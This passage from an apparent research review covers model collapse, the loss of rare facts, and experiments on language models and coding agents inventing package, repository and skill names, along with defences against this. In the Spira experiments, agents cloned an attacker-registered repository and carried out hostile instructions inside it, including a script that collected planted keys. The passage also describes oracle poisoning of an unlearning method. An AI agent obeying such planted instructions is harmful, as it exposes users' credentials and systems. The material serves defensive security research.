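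Accumulation prevents the runaway loss that Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean by model collapse, but the error can still be high because the extra synthetic data adds no new information about the world. By round ten, the accumulating model has 10,000 samples and an error of 0.17, worse than the 0.11 that the first model achieved with 1,000. Ten thousand real samples would have reduced the error to about 0.01.

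Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same limit as in the regression result for a much wider family of statistical models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk away from the true value, with smaller steps when the samples are larger. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, state that in a loop that uses only synthetic data, the sample size must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds to avoid collapse. In the table's intermediate case it grows exactly in proportion, so that case narrowly fails. Han and colleagues propose filtering the synthetic samples instead, but their filter has to be trained on samples already labelled as good or bad.

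### When keeping the real data is not enough

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) make the seemingly opposite claim that model collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. They also use linear regression, but they fix the synthetic share and ask what happens as the total amount of data grows.

Suppose a share p of the labels follows slightly wrong weights. A regression on the mixture settles on a weighted average, which differs from the true weights by p times the gap between the two sets. Since the error is squared, more data cannot push it below

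error floor ≈ p² × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the real and synthetic labels for the same input, ignoring noise. By model collapse, Dohmatob and colleagues mean that larger training sets stop improving performance.

Because the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, it is very small when the share is low. If the synthetic labels come from the first model in the previous example, the mismatch is 0.111. With a 1% share, the floor is then about 0.00001, and the ordinary error from limited data does not fall that low until the training set has about nine million samples. With a 10% share, the floor is about 0.001, and the ordinary error reaches it at about 90,000 samples. The claim about 1% is therefore correct, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the damage can be far too small to notice.

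The two findings are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps rising over the rounds of training, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as data grows. A developer could find that error does neither and quality levels off. That would still be expensive for the companies that build language models, since they rely on more data to improve them.

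Their definition of synthetic data covers any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so the floor also applies to human text that is systematically wrong. They found that giving the synthetic data less weight does not remove the floor unless its share eventually falls to zero. Poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, though this may reverse once a model is large enough to fit all its training examples exactly. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) similarly concludes that, for a simple statistical model of language, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, and that mixing in real data helps only if developers limit the amount of synthetic data.

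Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, tested how far the good news about accumulation extends. They considered general families of distributions, with each model fitted by maximum likelihood to all the real and synthetic data so far. Under certain conditions, the error in the model's parameters after any number of rounds T is, with high probability, at most a constant times

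√(log(4d/δ) / n)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of samples per round and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. It only affects how large n must be, and that requirement grows as a power of log T. The result holds even as the real data shrinks to a negligible share of the total.

The conditions are that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, that every model in the family can produce the same set of outputs, and that any small change in the parameters noticeably changes the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir then construct families that break some of these conditions. In one, the first model is an excellent approximation, but the second has a fixed chance of being a bad one, even though the training set still contains the real data. In each of these families, training on real data alone would have worked.

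They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. That is plausible for smoothness but less convincing for the condition on small parameter changes, because large networks usually have many parameters that can change together without affecting the output. The families that collapse are artificial, so they show that accumulation does not always prevent collapse, but not that language models are at risk.

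### Several models, and choices made before training

The web contains output from many models, and each developer's next model may learn from all of them. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. Real data is a source with no incoming arrows. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of real data. This is a stricter test than whether the error stays bounded.

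A model A that trains only on its own output collapses. A model B that trains on both A's output and a stable source also collapses, because each round brings in more of A's growing error. But if a model C trains only on stable sources, a model D that trains only on C's output does not collapse, even though D never trains on real data directly. Access to good data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if a model also keeps training on the output of a model without such access. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators. They assume that every model estimates the same truth, so they do not cover deliberate poisoning.

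*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies a setting in which every model learns from all the others. According to Wu and colleagues, its results suggest that this can improve the models while making them more alike. Greater similarity could lead more models to invent the same names.

A feedback loop can also do damage before training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies variable screening, a step that ranks thousands of possible inputs by how strongly they relate to the label and keeps only the top ones. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the ranking drifts, and the screen may drop an input that matters, which no later model can then use, however well its developers train it.

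Zhang and Chen showed this on a set of 71 biological samples with 4,088 gene-expression measurements each. Over the rounds, three screening methods chose inputs that overlapped less and less with those chosen from real labels. Predictions worsened even when the final model trained on real labels.

Accumulation helps here only if the combined labels still rank the relevant inputs above their competitors and there are enough samples to detect the difference. If the ranking has already reversed, more samples make the wrong order look more certain. Language model developers do something loosely similar when they use a model to decide which documents to keep, but Zhang and Chen's theorems cover only variable selection.

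### When bias grows and when it stays stable

Random losses can occur even if a model matches its training data on average. If the model consistently departs from that data in one direction, each round of training can push the next further in that direction. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied systems in which a model's outputs are added to human examples in later training data. They tracked measures of bias, such as gender bias in predictions, and found that how much bias grows depends on how closely the outputs behave like samples from the training distribution.

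Suppose 70% of sentences about surgeons in the training text use "he" and 30% use "she". A model that samples in those proportions adds text with the same 70–30 split, so the bias stays about the same. But if the model always picks the likelier word, every sentence it adds uses "he". Starting with 1,000 human sentences and adding 1,000 of these model sentences each round raises the share of "he" to 85% after one round and 97% after nine.

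Lowering the temperature has the same effect in a milder form. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned the 70–30 split produces "he" about 84% of the time. If that output replaces the training text, the next model produces "he" about 97% of the time, and the one after that about 99.9%. Adding the output to the existing text instead of replacing it would slow the drift, but the newest outputs would still use "he" more often than the text they were added to.

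The stabilising property is closely related to the calibration in Kalai and colleagues' theory. A model that matches its training distribution keeps existing biases roughly stable, but their bound implies that it must also keep hallucinating rare facts. Making a model favour its most likely answers may reduce some random errors but also make its output a more distorted source of training data.

### From lost facts to more guessing

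Kalai and colleagues link a calibrated model's errors to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data. Feedback loops could therefore increase hallucination if rare facts lose copies in each round of training, because the model could only guess at more of them. This is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not analyse repeated training, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorems do not distinguish true statements from false ones.

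In the earlier birthday example, the training text mentions 20 million people once and 5 million people 16 times each. Suppose a model memorises all 100 million statements perfectly and then generates a new text by sampling 100 million times from them. About 7.4 million of the people mentioned once disappear from the new text, but almost none of those mentioned 16 times do. If each new text replaces the last as training data, about 17 million of the 20 million are gone after ten rounds, compared with 0.3 million of the 5 million. A model trained on what remains would have to guess the missing birthdays or say that it does not know them.

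The singleton rate would not reflect the damage. It falls from 20% to about 7% after the first round, because the missing people no longer count and many of the others now appear more than once. Kalai and colleagues' bound weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, and the missing people no longer appear in that text. A test built from the new text could therefore show fewer errors while users who ask about those people get worse answers.

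Two effects could change this result in practice. A real model would invent birthdays for people absent from its training data, and the next model would learn some of those dates as facts. Accumulating data helps preserve correct birthdays, because the original statements stay in the data and each correct repetition adds another copy. The theory does not show which effect is larger in a real language model.

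An experiment could test whether the loss of rare facts drives hallucination when models are trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Researchers could write a training text about fictional people, with each birthday appearing 1, 2, 5, 16 or 100 times, and train models over several rounds. In one arm, each round's outputs would replace the earlier training text; in another, they would be added to it. A third arom would resample the original text without using a model, to separate the effect of lost copies from that of newly invented dates. After each round, researchers would ask every model for all the original birthdays and record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each starting count. If the hypothesis is right, wrong answers should rise first for the birthdays that appeared least often. If the models mostly refuse to answer, or if errors rise equally for common and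 rare birthdays, then the loss of rare facts does not drive hallucination in these loops.

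## Experiments on invented packages, repositories and skills

The theorems about error rates do not show how often models repeat the same invented name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the first large experiment on this question in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), measuring how often models invent package names and how often they repeat the same ones. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Later studies use it as their baseline, although the models they tested are now old.

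### How to count an invented package

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open-weight models. About half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. Fourteen models answered about 19,200 Python prompts and as many JavaScript prompts, and the other two answered only the Python prompts. Together, the 16 models produced 576,000 code samples.

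Code does not reliably show which packages it needs. A Python program that uses the image library Pillow, for example, contains the line "import PIL", because PIL is the name of the module inside the package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three other ways. They searched the answers for install commands, asked each model which packages its own code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the full lists of PyPI and npm packages on 10 January 2024.

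This rule can undercount invented packages, because it counts a package as real if an attacker has already registered the invented name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model cannot have learned about such a package.

The models in the 2024 experiment produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Counting repeats once, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 35.7% in JavaScript. Averaged over the models, the rate was 21.3% in JavaScript and 15.8% in Python.

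Most of these names came from the follow-up questions, not from install commands that a developer could paste. In the Python tests, install commands supplied only about 55,000 of the 1.2 million names. About 14% of the names from install commands did not exist, compared with 16% of all names, so the follow-up questions did not create the problem.

Few of the invented names looked like typos. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed by six or more. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for the wrong language.

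### How often the same name returns

For the repetition test, Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the original names, 43% came back in all ten runs, 18% in some of them, and 39% in none. An attacker has to register a name in advance, so the names that always return are the useful ones, and running a prompt once is enough to find them.

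The sample favours recurring names, because names that a model gives often are more likely to appear in it. Suppose a model answers a question with one false name half the time and with each of fifty others 1% of the time. The recurring name is only one of 51 false names, but it has a 50% chance of appearing in a single run. An attacker who runs each question once benefits from the same bias.

A low temperature may also have raised the 43% figure. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the questions about packages at 0.01, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. If the repetition test used the same settings, a name that came straight from the original question would return almost every time, while a name that depended on newly written code could change. That would fit the finding that some names always returned and others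 never did, though Spracklen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Most models have a default temperature between 0.7 and 1, so ordinary users might see less repetition.

Invented names are among the models' likely answers. Restricting the models to high-probability tokens did not lower the rate of invented names, and on average raised it slightly. For the OpenAI models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, but raising it to 2 increased the rate to 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5.

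The repetition test used identical wording each time, but developers phrase the same request in different ways and use different models. In the main experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker in 2024 would usually have had to target the users of a single model.

### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The current version, dated November 2026, covers 199,840 outputs. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of all package mentions, and 2.2% to 3.4% of outputs contained at least one. The last column of the table excludes outputs with no usable code.

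| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Outputs with an invented name | Outputs without usable code | Outputs with an invented name, among those with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

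Churilov counts an output as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, including an empty reply or the word "none". A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the share of outputs with an invented name but does not affect the share of package mentions that are invented. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the prompts, and it ranks worst by mentions and best by outputs. When only the prompts it answered are counted, it ranks in the middle. It names about 0.7 packages per answer, compared with about 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so each invented name makes up a larger share of its mentions. Rankings of coding assistants are therefore hard to interpret without refusal rates.

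Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as reliable as the commercial models of 2024. When the two languages are considered separately, reliability has improved in only one.

| Share of package mentions that were invented | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models, 2024 | 3.6% to 5.8% | 4.0% to 8.7% |
| Five models, 2026 | 4.4% to 6.0% | 1.7% to 2.9% |

All five newer models do worse in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 result. A change in method may explain part of this reversal. Churilov took names from import lines as well as install commands, although Spracklen and colleagues had deliberately avoided import lines. The name in an import line is normally the package name in JavaScript, but often differs from it in Python. Churilov corrected for this with a conversion table that covers only about 1,157 names. Any rarer mismatch counts as an invented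 package, which can only raise the Python rate.

The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. This could bias the rates in the opposite direction, making them lower than they would be on new questions.

The gap between open and commercial models disappeared in this experiment, but DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model tested. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they gave did not exist. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 100,896 names, 48% of them invented. Developers who run small models on their own computers may therefore still face the error rates of 2024. These counts also depend on method. The overall rate would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% if the researchers had treated modules that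 come with Python as missing packages.

### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies.

This is compatible with the 2024 finding that most invented names were each produced by only one model. On average, two of the newer models shared only 22% of their combined invented names. A small group of shared names accounts for much of the total because the models repeat those names often.

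Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, and companies train their models on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming convention to cases where it does not apply. Neither explanation has experimental support yet. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package, so they resemble real package names more closely than most of the names in the 2024 experiment did.

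An attacker could not register some of the 104 names. Four npm names belong to a section of the registry that the Ember software project controls, and PyPI blocks some names from registration. Churilov does not estimate how many remain available.

### Figures that Churilov has withdrawn

Earlier versions of the paper reported that invented names made up 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, that all five models invented the same 127 names, and that 53 of those were still available to register. Churilov has withdrawn these higher figures, but they still circulate. For example, the security company Secure.com repeated the 127 and the 53 in *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), published in July, before the correction.

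Two mistakes explain most of the difference in the rates. The earlier versions treated the import names of real packages as package names, so a correct line of code could count as an error. They also compared names with fixed package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were unresolved or minor cases.

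The figure of 127 was also a miscount, since the old method gives 139 names on the stored data. Churilov offers no replacement for the 53.

For the corrected version, Churilov checked the remaining names against the live registries in two rounds, on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it in both rounds. If the package existed, he compared its creation date with when the model had named it. He wrote down the main rules before the first check but kept them in a private repository, so readers have to trust him about the timing.

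### Links, accounts and build plugins

Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, built 439,138 prompts from Stack Overflow questions and gave them to four GPT and Llama models. Besides packages, the models invented web domains, GitHub accounts and links to content delivery networks, which host files for web pages to load directly. If such a link points to a package that does not exist, an attacker may be able to publish it, and the network would then deliver the attacker's code without the developer having to run an install command.

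The models did especially badly with plugins for continuous integration services, which automatically build and test software whenever its code changes. Most of the plugins they recommended did not exist. Sometimes they recommended a nonexistent version of a real plugin, which is harder for a developer to notice. Li and Gao also found that models invented more when a prompt explicitly asked them to recommend outside components.

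In the Go programming language, a package's name is usually a web address, often with a GitHub account name in it. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that more than half of the GitHub addresses its models gave for Go packages were invented. The models tended to give a real website but get the rest of the address wrong.

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmless Yet Harmful* that hostile text added to an agent's context can make the agent invent packages more often, even when the text looks innocent.

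### Repositories that are too new for the model

A coding agent can also download, or "clone", a project from GitHub. The address combines the owner's account name with the project's name. Users often remember only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how often the agent supplies the wrong owner. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, use the term HalluSquatting for slopsquatting aimed at agents, in which the resource the attacker registers contains hostile instructions for the agent.

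In one experiment, researchers asked six models for a command to clone each of 15 repositories, repeating each request 100 times per model. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub. For these, the models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time on average. For the other five, which were famous repositories from 2013 to 2018, they did so 0.9% of the time.

Models do worst on new repositories because their training data predates them. An owner's account name is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory, and the project's name seldom reveals it. The models got a repository right only if it had existed before their training data ended. Many people also want to download trending projects, so demand can peak before any model has learned the correct address. Spracklen and colleagues had found a smaller effect with packages, with hallucination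 rates about 10% higher for prompts about recently popular topics.

The two groups also differed in popularity, which GitHub measures in stars. The old repositories each had at least 184,000 stars, while the recent ones had at most 51,000. Popularity, as well as age, probably makes the owners of the old repositories appear far more often in the training data. A fairer test of age would compare old and new repositories that are equally well known.

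An attacker can use only some of the wrong addresses. Many answers named a real but unrelated GitHub account as the owner, which an outsider cannot register. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent repositories, the named account did not exist. The models often repeated answers, and for five of the ten recent projects, the most common answer across all six models named an unregistered account.

### What a web search changes

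The models in that test had no search tool. Spira and colleagues also tried two coding assistants that could look up the address. Google's Gemini CLI seldom searched, and 82% of the usable addresses it produced for recent repositories were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of the six models searched in most runs and were wrong 1.5% to 8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of its runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time on average.

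In further runs in Cursor CLI, the address was right 93.4% of the time after a search and wrong 99.1% of the time without one. The models chose when to search, so this was not a controlled test, but the gap is too large for that choice to explain much of it.

Small changes in wording affected whether the models searched. When the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and was wrong in 12%. When the user asked it to print a command to clone the same project, it searched in 2% and was wrong in 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when asked to print the command. None of the nine phrasings tested was safe with every model.

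### Skills with two names

Skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, have a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier, and it may get it wrong by dropping a word or building a new identifier from the display name. This error can affect both old and new skills.

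Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials, it arrived at an identifier that nobody had registered. They also asked for ClawHub's second most downloaded skill 40 times, using four models. None of the attempts produced the right identifier, and 38 produced the same unregistered one.

Of the 14 skills, seven had names containing a word that the assistant was prone to drop, and seven had display names that differed from their identifiers. The assistant handled such names very badly. Because the sample was not random, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often the assistant fails across the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub.

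The paper's abstract reports invented identifiers in up to 85% of cases for repositories and up to 100% for skills. The rates varied widely with the model, the assistant, the resource and the wording of the request. Some repository figures in the paper are higher than 85%, since several models never named the right owner of a recent project. Someone whose assistant always searches first could see a rate close to zero.

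### From a wrong name to a download

In the last set of repository tests, Spira and colleagues registered the most common wrong address for one trending project and asked six coding assistants to clone the project. Each test had 20 trials. Depending on the assistant, it downloaded the researchers' copy in 7 to 20 trials and also carried out hostile instructions in the copy in 4 to 13. These instructions included running a script that collected fake passwords and keys the researchers had planted.

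According to the paper's ethics statement, Spira and colleagues published only harmless copies of the real repository and skills, and added the hostile instructions to files on their own machines. According to one passage in the results, however, the registered repository briefly contained hostile instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test GitHub's or ClawHub's malware detection. ClawHub told them that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because its automated reviews and scans block malicious releases.

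The researchers typed every request themselves. Their results show that an agent will fetch a resource under an invented name, but not how many real users leave out the owner's name or use an assistant that does not search. The package experiments are further from real use. Nobody installed anything in them, so they cannot show whether any developer installs an invented package, which depends on how many people ask the question and whether they check the answer. Churilov's data on later registrations do not show this either, because they count only people who claimed a name.

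The companies that Spira and colleagues contacted disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, not a vulnerability in its platform. Anthropic and OpenAI said that such model errors fell outside their bug bounty programmes. Google filed a bug with the product team. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the names most likely to attract attackers.

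## Experiments on defences against invented names

The usual advice to developers is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check catches names that nobody has registered, which would only have caused an error, but it lets through names that an attacker has already registered and real packages unrelated to the task.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python and needs the package tabula-py. A model may suggest "pip install tabula" instead. PyPI has a package called tabula, but it is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last released in November 2012. Schipper looked up four names of this kind on 2 September 2026, and all four existed.

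The check also raises false alarms, for example on "@ember/service", which is a correct import in the JavaScript framework Ember but not a separate package on npm. Schipper searched a month of his own coding agents' transcripts and found 34 different package names in install commands. The only one missing from the registries was a package he had written but never published. These transcripts come from one developer's laptop, so they are weak evidence of how common either error is.

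### Looking beyond whether a package exists

In *Names Can Hurt*, the source of Schipper's four names, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that looks up each package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier checks whether its name and registry record look suspicious. When the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and a larger model takes over if that fails. On 300 hand-written prompts, 76% of runs ended with code that the detector accepted. The larger model produced accepted code for only 14 of the 85 prompts it received, perhaps because both models came from the Llama family.

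The detector flagged 179 package names, and 90 of them were already on PyPI. This does not support Raj and Sahu's conclusion that about half of the models' invented names were already registered, as squats or low-quality lookalikes, because many of the 90 flags may have been for correct code. The detector reads import lines as well as install commands, and "import tabula" is the correct way to use tabula-py. A conversion table handles such mismatches, but the detector consults it only when PyPI has no package under the import name, so that attackers can't get a package approved automatically by registering an import name. Of the 90 flags, 54 were for six names, including "pil" and "tabula", that are the correct import names of well-known projects. The danger arises if a developer or agent later sees an error about a missing module and runs "pip install tabula" instead of "pip install tabula-py".

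The classifier relies mostly on two facts, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. An attacker can easily supply both.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each import with a probability that it is bad. A name missing from PyPI scores about 0.98. A package registered within the past 180 days scores between 0.25 and 0.40 if it has another warning sign, such as an empty author field. These lower scores are the researchers' own estimates, and each works like a tally of past cases. An empty author field starts at 3 bad packages out of 10, or 0.30. If a reviewer finds that a flagged package is legitimate, the tally becomes 3 out of 11, or 0.27.

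Hillah and colleagues had six models write 1,134 code samples for realistic tasks, and none imported a package that did not exist. Those tasks mostly call for mainstream libraries, which may explain why the result is better than Churilov's for similar models. The team also collected 600 samples from prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. For these samples, the registry records produced ten extra flags, all for two recently registered packages that the prompts had named. Each flag scored 0.30, too low to block an installation at a threshold of 0.5. Hillah and colleagues do not claim either package is malicious. Their rule can alert a reviewer to a new package, but the experiment does not show that it can distinguish an attacker's package from a beginner's.

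### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Other defences try to stop the model from producing invented names. Retrieval looks up real packages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. In self-checking, the model reviews and revises its own answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples without invented names.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning as defences against invented package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of their results. Retrieval reduced the share of invented packages from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek-Coder, and self-checking reduced it from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama. Fine-tuning reduced it much more, to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and 10.3% for CodeLlama, but made both models much worse at coding. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder's success rate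 on the first attempt fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

A defence can also lower the rate of invented names while making the model less useful. When Liu and colleagues combined retrieval with self-checking in a new test, CodeLlama's rate fell from 6.3% to 1.3%, but the number of packages it recommended fell from 1,004 to 231.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven defences that need no further training. It tests them on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Two of the defences are retrieval and self-checking, and the other five change how the software picks tokens. One of these five sets the temperature to zero. Another, "nudging", lets a second model supply the next token when the main model's confidence is low. A third, "DoLa", compares scores from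 the model's early and late layers and favours tokens whose scores rise between them.

The researchers also wrote hostile prompts that told the model to install and use a package that does not exist. The table gives the share of recommended packages that were invented, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language.

| Defence | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that name a fake package |
|---|---|---|
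| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-checking | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Temperature zero | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval had the lowest average rates of invented names, but in JavaScript it increased the rate for seven of the eight models and raised the average by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm index or the retrieval settings. In the other three languages, retrieval lowered the average by 11 to 25 points. Nudging looks weak mainly because it failed on the two DeepSeek models. Without them, its average rate on ordinary prompts is about 17%, the same as retrieval's.

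None of these defences is adequate against a prompt that contains a fake name. Changing how the software picks tokens cannot help much, because the name is already in the prompt and nothing checks whether the package exists. Self-checking gave Llama 3.1 8B its lowest hallucination rates in every language, on both kinds of prompt, but did little for the smallest models.

Some defences also damaged the code. With nudging, 29% of the Rust programs that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote had syntax errors. The researchers did not test retrieval on complete programs, so its effect on the quality of such programs is unknown.

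### Allowing only names on a list

PackMonitor makes it impossible for a model to finish an install command with an unlisted name. Liu and colleagues built it from a list of the 706,618 packages on PyPI. Before the model runs, they convert the list into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow each possible beginning of a name. The software then works as follows:

1. A parser reads the model's output as it appears and waits for "pip install" inside a code block.
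2. After that command, the automaton finds every token that could continue the current text towards a listed name.
3. The software gives all other tokens a probability of zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and picks a token.
4. It allows a space or a new line only when the text so far is a complete listed name.

Suppose the list contains only tabula, tabula-py and tabulate, and the model has written "pip install tabula". It gives "-extract" a probability of 60%, "-py" 25%, and ending the name 15%. PackMonitor removes "-extract" because no listed name starts that way, which raises "-py" to 62.5% and ending the name to 37.5%. The model can no longer invent "tabula-extract", but its chance of recommending tabula, the unrelated table formatter from 2012, has risen from 15% to 37.5%.

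In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero. DeepSeek-Coder went from 155 invented names among 1,847 recommendations to none among 1,648. Answers took 7% to 28% longer on average. A rate of zero means that every recommended name was on the list, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the packages were safe or suited the task. HumanEval scores did not change, but those problems ask for short functions and seldom involve installing anything, so PackMonitor had little opportunity to affect the scores.

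Once an attacker registers an invented name on PyPI, any list copied from PyPI afterwards will include it. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly so that the model can suggest new packages, but each update also adds any names that attackers have registered since the last one. An organisation could avoid this by using PackMonitor with its own list of approved packages, an option the tool supports.

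The tested version of PackMonitor covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers. A model can still write an invented name in a requirements file, which lists the packages to install later for a project. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token scores, so developers who use a commercial model through a website cannot add it themselves.

### Training against the registry

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) change the model itself, using a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers coding prompts, and a program checks every package name in the answers against the registry. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. A further term in the training objective keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. The method then varies the prompts to find new invented names and repeats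 the process.

For a real name, the training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the name. The loss falls as p rises. For an invented name, the loss in the paper simplifies to

log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the original model's probability for the answer containing the name, p_new is the current model's, and β sets the strength of the suppression. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.10 once the probability is a tenth of its original value. By then there is little left to gain, so the pressure on the model weakens. This helps to avoid the damage that stronger forms of unlearning can cause.

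The procedure is a deliberate data feedback loop. It adapts an earlier technique that uses model collapse to remove chosen content from a model, in this case invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues report that it reduced the rate of invented packages by 88%, including on prompt variations that were not in the training data, while maintaining performance on coding benchmarks. It balanced these two goals much better than the fine-tuning in the 2024 study.

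The weakness is that the method counts any registered name as real. Suppose a model often recommends "stormlog-reader", the invented package from the earlier example. The method suppresses the name if nobody has registered it when training starts, but if an attacker has registered it by then, the check labels it as real and training makes the model recommend it more often. This is a form of oracle poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the source that supplies the labels. Names that the model repeats often are especially exposed because they are likely to appear in the answers used for training.

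Registering a name has less effect after training has suppressed it, because the model then rarely produces it. Developers could also take their labels from an old copy of the registry, or count a package as real only if it has a long history. However, using an old copy would also suppress the names of genuine new packages.

### Search tools in coding agents

Spira and colleagues found that agents in their tests did far better after a search, so they suggest requiring a search before every download and giving the agent examples of requests handled this way.

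The security company Trend Micro tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor in 2025. According to Park's *Slopsquatting*, the company's researchers gave eleven models 100 web development tasks, then chose the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand in the agents. The agents produced roughly half as many invented names as the models alone. Cursor, which had access to live web search and up-to-date documentation, did better than the other agents, but the report's text gives no figure for it.

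The improvement is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the ten worst tasks, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt even without new tools. A language model also wrote the tasks, and some asked for libraries that do not exist. One requested the "latest Nebula framework" and four other libraries by name, and Codex CLI answered with four package names that were not on PyPI. The result therefore partly measures whether an agent will challenge a false request. Agents may do better on more ordinary requests, and the models tested, from 2025, are now old.

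Search can also introduce mistakes. Park found that Cursor sometimes took a name from documentation for JavaScript and used it in a Python project.

### Controls outside the model

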